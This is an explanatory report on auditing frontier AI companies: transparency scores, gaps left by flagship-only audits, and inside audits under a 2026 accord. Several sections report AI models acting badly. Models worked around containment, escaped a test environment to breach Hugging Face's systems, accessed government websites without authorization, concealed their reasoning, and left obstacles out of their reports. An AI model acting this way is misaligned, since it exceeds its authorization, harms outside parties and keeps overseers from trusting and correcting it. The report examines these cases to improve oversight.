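The new evidence rule explains much of the rise in 2024. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 questions on average. If each disclosure earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, not far above the 37 of 2023. Readers still learned things that companies had kept to themselves. But the rise mostly shows that companies reveal more when researchers ask them for a report, and it is weak evidence of what they would have published unprompted.

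The fall in 2025 is harder to explain. New companies account for some of it, since xAI and Midjourney scored only 14 each. Leaving them out raises the average to about 45, still well below 58. Six companies scored lower than in 2024: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Because the questions were revised, a change of 2 or even 6 points means little.

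Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may account for much of its drop in score. Anthropic also stopped submitting one but lost only 5 points. Meta lost about half its score even though it submitted a report in 2025, so a missing report can't explain its drop.

Rankings within each edition are somewhat safer to compare than average scores, because harder questions tend to lower everyone's score. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because the new questions may suit some companies better than others.

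The best evidence of a decline comes from specific facts that a company used to disclose and no longer does. AI21 Labs, for example, reported the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its flagship model in 2024, but reported none of them in 2025. The series can therefore show that particular companies became more or less open about particular things, but not that the industry became 21 points more transparent and then lost most of the gain.

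The Future of Life Institute has kept its questions steadier, carrying over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, but comparing its grades across editions still needs care. Mistral joined the index in 2026 and came last, which lowered the average score from 1.39 to 1.27 on a scale where a C is 2.0. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C in the summary table and as a C+ in the text. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so whether its grade fell depends on how the score is rounded.

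An auditor who has to change the questions can still compare scores with the previous year's by using both the old and new sets for one year. Suppose a company scored 58 last year and now scores 52 on the old questions and 40 on the new ones. Of the 18-point fall, 12 points come from the change of questions. The other 6 come from changes in what the company disclosed, if the auditor kept the same rules for evidence and for choosing the model.

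## Models that a flagship-only audit leaves out

An audit that covers only each company's flagship can miss models that the developer considers too weak to count, that specialise in one kind of work, or that the public can't use. Cases of each came to light between April 2025 and November 2026, and most involve OpenAI. That doesn't show that OpenAI behaved worse than its rivals, since a company that discloses its problems gives outsiders more to examine.

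### GPT-4.1 and the label "not a frontier model"

In April 2025, OpenAI launched the GPT-4.1 family of models without a system card. A spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card. OpenAI accepted that the model was better and faster than GPT-4o but argued, according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, that it added no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as images or sound) or new ways of interacting with it. Critics in the research community replied that OpenAI was lowering its transparency standards.

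Whether OpenAI owed a report on GPT-4.1 depends on how the auditor reads the July 2023 scope sentence. If the baseline moves, a report was due only if GPT-4.1 beat the whole industry as of April 2025, and OpenAI claimed only that it beat some of its own models on certain tests. If the baseline is fixed in 2023, GPT-4.1 had to beat GPT-4, which it almost certainly did. OpenAI reported in its launch post that paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, 80% of the time. An accusation should rest on the moving baseline, so an auditor shouldn't accuse OpenAI of breaking this promise. The critics had a better case when they complained that OpenAI had departed from normal practice, because developers usually published such reports.

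Wan and colleagues treated o3 as OpenAI's flagship for 2025. It came out in the same month as GPT-4.1 and had a system card, so an auditor who looked only at o3 would find nothing missing. An auditor who checked both releases would find a report for only one of them and would have to explain why GPT-4.1 was probably exempt. GPT-4.1 would still score above zero on some of the seven public reporting indicators, because its launch post described its abilities and Wang and colleagues had accepted OpenAI's general usage policies as a report on inappropriate uses. But it had no published account of its safety tests.

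OpenAI first offered the family only to developers, through its API. A month later it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and gave free and paying users the smaller GPT-4.1 mini in place of its predecessor. Free users therefore had a model from a family that OpenAI considered too minor for a separate safety report. Some safety results did appear at about that time. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), lower than both o3 and GPT-4o mini. It did much better on jailbreak prompts written by people, scoring 0.96.

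### Grok 4, a gap in the flagship itself

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a system card. In this case the company couldn't argue that the model was a minor one, because Grok 4 was its newest and most advanced. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI had not joined the White House commitments but had signed the ones in Seoul, which include promises to disclose a model's capabilities and inappropriate uses and to be open about risk assessments. xAI didn't respond to her questions about whether a card existed.

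Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had skipped safety testing. He wrote that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn* reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI also criticised the release, though he was reluctant to comment on a competitor. Marks and Barak worked for rivals, but anyone could check that the report was missing, and Willison (2025) also observed on his weblog that Grok 4 had no model card.

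An auditor of xAI's flagship would have found this gap at once. xAI's score is less clear for testing than for reporting. An auditor who accepts a statement from a company's adviser could give xAI credit for testing, but one who follows Wang and colleagues' rule would give it zero for both testing and reporting, because xAI had published nothing that showed what it tested.

A flagship audit could still miss xAI if it covered a commitment the company had not signed. Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories, so their study does not include xAI. A check on a single date could also make the problem look isolated, although Nolan reported that xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without disclosing safety tests either. The cut-off date would also determine whether a card published two months after the launch counted as missing or present, as with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

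### GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards for internal use

OpenAI did publish a system card when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. The dispute was about OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which rates models by how dangerous their abilities are and sets safeguards for each level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) records the company's first decision to treat a launch as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI lacked definitive proof that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

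The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating also required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant the extra safeguards to apply only when a High cyber rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

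The system card weakens OpenAI's position. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. US government testers, who had early access, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, which is serious evidence of long-range autonomy, though not proof. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it considered this inadequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI had come close to admitting that it lacked the required protection.

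OpenAI also published its interpretation in the same document that announced the release. An auditor should judge a company by the text in force when it acted, and an explanation published alongside the disputed act is weak evidence of what the text meant before. Still, OpenAI may have sincerely intended the narrower meaning, and it was the one that drew attention to the problem. An outsider can fairly conclude that OpenAI's compliance depended on a reading of its promise that it hadn't published before the release, and on an ability that it couldn't measure well.

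California's SB 53 made breaches more serious, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write. The state attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

An auditor who covered only OpenAI's leading general-purpose model in February 2026 would probably have chosen GPT-5.2. OpenAI had not rated any model before GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity, so the audit would not have examined the disputed safeguards. It could have recorded the safeguards clause as inapplicable while OpenAI was selling a model to which it arguably applied. A month later, according to OpenAI's release notes, the general-purpose GPT-5.4 incorporated GPT-5.3-Codex's coding abilities. An auditor in March would therefore have had to consider whether the clause applied to the flagship.

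A flagship-only audit can also miss open-weight models if the company's flagship is closed. In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of an open-weight model to do more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that a company can't take weights back once it has released them, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). An auditor who examined only OpenAI's closed flagship would have missed the delay, which was evidence in the company's favour.

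### Promises that cover unreleased models

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex were sold to customers, so an auditor could have found them on a product list. Models that only the developer's staff can use are harder to find, and many commitments don't apply to them.

OpenAI's framework only partly covers unreleased models. Under it, OpenAI won't release a model rated High without safeguards (Fortune, 2026). At the higher Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*).

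| Promise | Does it cover a model the company has not released? |
|---|---|
| White House: red-team new models and report on them | No, because both clauses concern releases |
| White House: protect model weights | Yes, for models in scope |
| Seoul: assess risks | Yes, for frontier models, before deployment and "as appropriate" before and during training |
| Seoul: stop if risks can't be kept below the company's thresholds | Yes, because it covers development as well as deployment |
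| OpenAI's framework: safeguards before releasing a model rated High | No |
| OpenAI's framework: safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity | Yes, but OpenAI adds the condition of long-range autonomy |
| OpenAI's framework: halt development at the Critical level | Yes |

An auditor who examines only the flagship model therefore can't fully assess compliance with the Seoul commitments or a framework like OpenAI's. This matters less for the White House commitments, where it mainly affects the three indicators on model-weight security.

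### A model in use inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring and saw it take unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, including working around restrictions meant to contain it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

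OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions when it tested them on a small set of the earlier situations. It judged the missed actions to be of low severity and says it saw no serious circumvention in the weeks after access resumed. It gave no percentages.

A flagship-only audit would have missed this model, which had no product page. Outsiders had a clue that it existed, because OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Auditors can use such announcements to start a list of unreleased models, but the list will leave out any model that a company doesn't mention.

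Under the White House commitments, the only model-specific question is whether OpenAI protected the weights. Under the Seoul commitments, the auditor must first decide whether use by staff counts as deployment. If it does, OpenAI should have assessed the risks beforehand. The failures show that its tests were incomplete, but they don't show that it skipped the assessment. OpenAI plausibly argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Its decision to start with limited access made the failures easier to contain.

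That approach still depends on good monitoring, because staff often give a model access to real systems. An Anthropic spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...*. The article relayed a November 2026 Axios report in which unnamed sources described internal models that had concealed how they reached their answers.

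Companies now publish some information about internal use, but usually for models they go on to release. The internal deployment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less than a page long, while more than 25 pages cover how well people and software can monitor the model's reasoning and actions. An auditor who scores only whether such a section exists would give full credit for very little detail.

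### Models under test that reached outside systems

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. Nolan reported that one was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. In a September 2026 report on the limits OpenAI planned for GPT-6 Astra, Fortune wrote that the unreleased model had played a key role and that OpenAI had later deactivated it.

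Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Calvin thought the unreleased one seemed to meet the criteria. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed, based on a plain reading of the criteria, but acknowledged that the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws used in the incident might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't say whether either model had reached the level, but promised a technical report after its review. Johnston also returned to the February dispute. He argued that models that had operated independently for days clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer explain missing safeguards by saying its models lacked it.

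Johnston's point is strong for these models, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. The Critical rating is harder for outsiders to verify. In September, OpenAI described Astra as the first model it planned to *release* that met the Critical threshold, so an unreleased model could have met it earlier. An auditor should ask OpenAI for the rating of every model involved in the incident, including the one it deactivated, and the date of each rating.

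A flagship-only audit would have covered part of this incident, because GPT-5.6 Sol was a plausible flagship. But an auditor who read only the product's documents would have learned little about the failure of the company's test environment. Testing a model isn't the same as deploying it internally, so a promise limited to internal deployment might not cover the incident. The Seoul promise to assess risks during training and OpenAI's promise to halt development come closer to covering it.

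Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as OpenAI, penetrated other companies' systems during tests, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). In June, OpenAI models accessed four Australian government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation. Australia learned of this only in September, from an email to a public mailbox, so an audit with a cut-off of 31 August would have missed it. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so auditors should expect the record for the summer to grow.

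In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, set out a procedure for addressing these risks. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools. Because these commitments explicitly cover unreleased models, an auditor can ask for the review at each stage. An audit of only the released flagship would examine a single example selected by the company and miss any model that failed an early review.

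### GPT-6.1 Astra, trained and withheld

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reported her view that a model that never oversteps may give up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models.

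In KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed the decision but argued that independent regulators should verify safety. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge thought it showed how much more OpenAI had to do. Both reactions are reasonable. OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its test results, and that is better evidence that testing affects its decisions than a published report would be. But outsiders have only OpenAI's description of the fault.

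An auditor who examined only OpenAI's flagship in October would have covered GPT-6 Astra and missed its withheld successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI owed no public report on GPT-6.1 Astra under the White House commitments, because it never released the model. But leaving the model out of an audit of the company's framework would be a serious omission, and in this case would hide good conduct. The auditor would also have no reason to ask whether OpenAI's own staff continued to use the model. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but she used the phrase "extremely high bar" only for models it ships to users.

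A decision to withhold a model may also be temporary. Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public earlier in 2026, then released a version of it several months later. OpenAI planned to keep refining the model behind GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the new system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the released model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault. An auditor would want to compare the results for all three models, but can't do so without a report on GPT-6.1 Astra.

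### Arguments for exempting lesser models

Companies have a fair case for not reporting on every model in full, because safety testing takes so much work. For GPT-5.3-Codex, outside testers spent 3,526 hours on just one of OpenAI's safeguards, nearly two years of full-time work for one person. A developer that had to test every small update this thoroughly would release fewer updates, or its testers would have less time for its most dangerous model.

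This argument justifies testing some models less, but it does not justify publishing nothing. GPT-4.1 had safety scores within about a month of its launch. If they came from OpenAI's own tests, as seems likely, the company could have put them in a one- or two-page card with little effort. The card would also have shown readers which tests OpenAI had left out.

Companies can also argue that a model weaker than those already available adds little risk. GPT-4.1 partly supports this argument, since OpenAI had stronger models and had reported on them. But a weaker model can also have weaker safeguards. GPT-4.1 did worse than a smaller model on StrongReject, though its result on human-written jailbreaks was reassuring, and readers needed a report to weigh this mixed evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex shows that a specialised model can rank below the flagship overall and still be the first to reach a dangerous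 level in one field. The companies' reasoning also favours covering the models that OpenAI used or tested internally, because the unreleased model in the July incident was more capable than the one on sale.

The third defence is that an existing report may cover a closely related model. OpenAI used this reasoning in its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex. The people who spent those 3,526 hours worked with earlier models, from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI judged that a newer model would probably not change the results much. That assumption is sensible for a filter that sits outside the model, and the UK's AI Security Institute also tested the filter with GPT-5.3-Codex itself.

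The same assumption would have been wrong about the model's abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional hacking puzzles and beat it only narrowly, by 90% to 87%, on a test of finding flaws in web applications. Yet OpenAI treated only GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, because only that model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three cyber tests. An auditor who relied on the older model's report would have missed the change that caused the February dispute.

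Derivatives can also differ from the original in their safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a distilled model can acquire the original's advanced abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI was writing about outsiders who copy its models without permission. A developer that distils its own model can add safeguards again, but the auditor needs evidence that it did so, which the original model's report can't provide.

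One report can cover several models if it gives separate results for each. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and gives OpenAI's conclusion that Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement while Sol did not. An auditor can accept such a report for a lesser model if the report names that model, lists how it differs from the related model, and shows which tests the company repeated on the lesser one.

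## Setting the scope when the auditor has inside access

An auditor working inside a company can ask for a list of every model the company has trained, including those it abandoned or kept for its own staff. The auditor can also read the test records behind a system card and interview the people who ran the tests. But the company decides whether to let the auditor in, and the two usually agree first on what the auditor will examine, for how long, with which documents and staff, and what it may publish. Auditors call this agreement an engagement. Wang and colleagues could choose their scope without anyone's permission, but in an engagement the company under audit helps choose it and often pays for the work.

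### The four clauses of the 2026 accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, made outside audits a voluntary commitment. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The accord is one page long (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, 2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four clauses in full.

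Each company first promises "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that the models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". The accord's introduction mentions "frontier models" without defining them, but the clause refers only to "its models" and sets no threshold. A cautious auditor would therefore list every model the company is training or using and concentrate on the strongest.

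Because the clause covers training, it applies to models long before their release. It is less clear whether it covers testing. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, which is arguably neither training nor deployment. But the wording about hacking is not limited to those stages, so the better reading is that it also covers models being tested.

The company also promises to empower an internal team, which must ensure that "the controls, monitoring, and detection" work as intended and that any problems get fixed. The clause doesn't specify whether this team must be separate from the staff who run the controls, but the board clause suggests that it must, since it lists the teams operating the controls separately from the internal and external auditors.

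The clause on an independent external auditor or evaluator sets the scope of the outside audit, which is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The auditor doesn't have to decide whether any model is safe. "As intended" presumably means as the company intended. If a company designs a monitor to review 2% of its agents' tasks and it reviews exactly 2%, the monitor is operating as intended, even though it leaves 98% of tasks unreviewed. Financial auditors address this by asking both whether a control is well designed and whether it works. The accord clearly requires only the second question. An auditor could argue for asking the first as well, because the company promised "robust" controls, but the company would have to agree to include it in the engagement.

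The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reads the clause more broadly, as calling for an audit of both the controls and the internal team. The text better supports the narrower reading, which doesn't cover whether anyone fixed the problems the team found.

Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. None of the four clauses requires the company to publish a report or sets a frequency for audits. Outsiders may therefore never learn whether an auditor found no problems or was not allowed to look for them.

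Critics have noticed other gaps. The accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), although the companies agreed to meet and develop standards. The Cato Institute welcomes a company's freedom to pick an auditor without government licensing, but asks who decides whether controls are "robust", what sanctions the government could impose, and what would happen if a new developer never signed. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells this kind of assurance, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the accord.

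In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who believes that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

### What the signatories have done since

On 3 December 2026, the six companies and the administration set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet.

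This sequence is awkward for auditors, because a company may hire one a month before the standards exist. The first audits will probably rely on each company's own description of its controls. The White House also described the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which is closer to testing models than the accord's wording is. Companies that want a narrow audit can therefore cite the accord in response to critics who cite the December statement to argue for a wider one.

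OpenAI had already started. On 16 November it announced agreements with four research groups, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes as a pilot. Embedded assessors work inside a company for a time instead of testing its models from outside. OpenAI said that the work also supports its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each group will examine, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports many of the terms. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.)

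| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models, some unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff to make available |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed access", narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
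| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | "Deep access", which the announcement doesn't define |

None of the four groups examines the whole company. Apollo's work on safeguards and METR's on monitoring come closest to the accord's wording. Goodfire is partly an adviser, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its advice may well make the models safer, but Goodfire would be poorly placed to audit the same training later. None of the four is described as checking how OpenAI protects its model weights.

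An auditor also has to compare the pilot with a second promise, Sam Altman's pledge on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

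In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, though it plausibly satisfies the accord. This seems right, because the pledge set a level of access and the accord does not. Anyone auditing OpenAI's commitments should report a separate result for each promise.

Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness, a possible conflict of interest. In mid-September it announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. The two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. Accenture may therefore see more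 than OpenAI's assessors do but have a stronger commercial reason to be lenient.

### Other designs for inside audits

Altman promised to match a plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Amodei wants embedded teams to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". The audit would therefore cover the company's conduct, with models examined as evidence of it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development processes. A legal duty would make it harder for a company to refuse an evaluator altogether, but it would not settle who chooses the evaluator or which models the evaluator sees unless the law also covered those points.

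Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits. Singer and colleagues describe Illinois as one of the states following California's SB 53, which lets companies design their own safeguards and empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. A single model is an impractical scope for a yearly audit. Between February and November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, among others. An annual auditor would do better to examine the procedures that applied throughout the year and use that year's models to check them. Even so, the auditor might not learn of a fault in February until the company had replaced the model.

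*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) describes reviews in which an independent reviewer assesses whether a company complies with its own safety framework. The paper sets out options for who does the review, what information they use, when they do it and how much the public learns, and groups them into minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. Limiting the audit to the company's framework makes it easier to define, because the company has already written down the standard, but any weakness in that standard also weakens the audit. If a company removes a pledge to pause, for example, later compliance reviews will no longer cover it.

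Miles Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on audits of frontier developers. He and his colleagues propose a broader scope, in which auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and also judge its systems and practices against outside standards, so that the audit doesn't rely on the company's intentions alone. Their assurance levels range from audits of a system over a limited time to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company.

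| Design | Unit | Period | Who sets the scope | What may be withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External auditor under the 2026 accord | Controls, monitoring and detection | Not specified | Not specified, but the company hires the auditor | Not specified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and safeguards | Four months | An agreement between the two | Information that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
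| Compliance review (Homewood and colleagues) | The company's safety framework | Several options | The framework, plus the options the company adopts | Several options for what the public learns |
| Frontier audit (Brundage and colleagues) | Claims, systems and practices | From limited to continuous | Partly the assurance level | Sensitive details, from the public but not from the auditor |

The accord's row is the emptiest, so each company and its auditor will have to decide these points between them.

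### Auditing the organization or its models

Controls usually outlast models. A rule about who can copy model weights, or a review before staff may use a new model, can stay in place through many releases, and it also applies to models that no customer ever sees. Test results go out of date faster, so February findings about GPT-5.3-Codex are weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that doesn't affect a record of who approved an internal deployment. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

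A control that looks sound in its documentation can still fail for a particular model. OpenAI's tests, for example, missed the unwanted actions of its long-running internal model, and an auditor who checked only whether the tests took place would have found nothing wrong. The same case can also support organizational audits, since OpenAI's monitoring made up for the failure of its tests, and a test of the model alone would not have revealed that.

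Some people who know the limits of model tests also defend them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that results often don't mean much outside the settings of the test, but he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to serve very long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluation results among the best evidence about model safety. Both work for groups that do this kind of research, but their claims are modest, and nobody could support Mallen's conclusion by reading a company's procedures.

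Inside access lets an auditor combine the approaches by tracing each control through particular models. Suppose a company had 12 models in training or use during the year, and its rules required a safety review before staff could use any of them, but it skipped the review for two. If the auditor picks three models at random, the chance of missing both failures is (10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (12 × 11 × 10), or about 55%. With six models, it is still 23%. Checking whether a review exists takes little time, so the auditor should do it for all 12. Testing models is expensive, so the auditor can limit it to two or three, such as the most capable one, the one with the widest internal access and one whose review looks thin.

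An auditor with inside access should also draw incidents from the company's full log, not just from the news. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet.

### Why wider tests give noisier results

An auditor with enough access to test many agents working together on real tools may still have reason to test a simpler arrangement. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, warned that moving "from model to system to multi-agent" introduces many more sources of variance. A model's answers differ from run to run. A system adds variation from its tools, filters and instructions, and several agents add variation from how they respond to one another.

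Suppose an auditor measures how often agents exceed their permissions, and scores each run from 0 to 100. For the model alone, the standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) is 3 points. The system's other parts add independent variation of 4 points, and interaction between agents adds another 12. Independent sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

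- Model: 3 points
- System: √(3² + 4²) = 5 points
- Several agents: √(3² + 4² + 12²) = 13 points

The uncertainty of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. To reduce this uncertainty to 1 point, the auditor needs 9 runs of the model, 25 of the system and 169 of the group of agents. If the auditor has time for only 25 runs, the group's average is uncertain by 2.6 points, which could hide a real difference between two models.

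Auditors should give a wide test more time rather than avoid it, because testing a single model, however precisely, can't reveal a fault that appears only when agents cooperate. Ryan Greenblatt, one of three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's offices, admitted that the field lacks good approaches for overseeing many agents that work together. The team spent only six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

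### How a client can narrow an engagement

A company can get a favourable report without falsifying anything. It can ask for an audit of the controls it trusts most, offer the models it has documented best, or leave too little time for difficult tests. In Desai's example, an auditing firm agrees to a narrow scope and reports favourably, and customers then mistake its limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system.

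Time is perhaps the simplest limit to impose. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before release. It narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

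Evaluators accept such terms because, as former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put it, the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who refuses may get no access at all, and the company can look for a more accommodating evaluator. METR disclosed that its access to non-public models and free computing power gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers, although it says it doesn't otherwise take payment from them.

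Companies have legitimate reasons for some limits. A thief could steal the weights from an assessor who holds a copy, and private messages may concern employees' health or pay. But broad grounds for withholding, such as the "technical infeasibility" in Apollo's terms, can justify refusing nearly anything unless someone outside the company reviews their use. The engagement should require the company to give a reason for each refusal, and the auditor should be free to publish how many requests the company refused and what those requests concerned.

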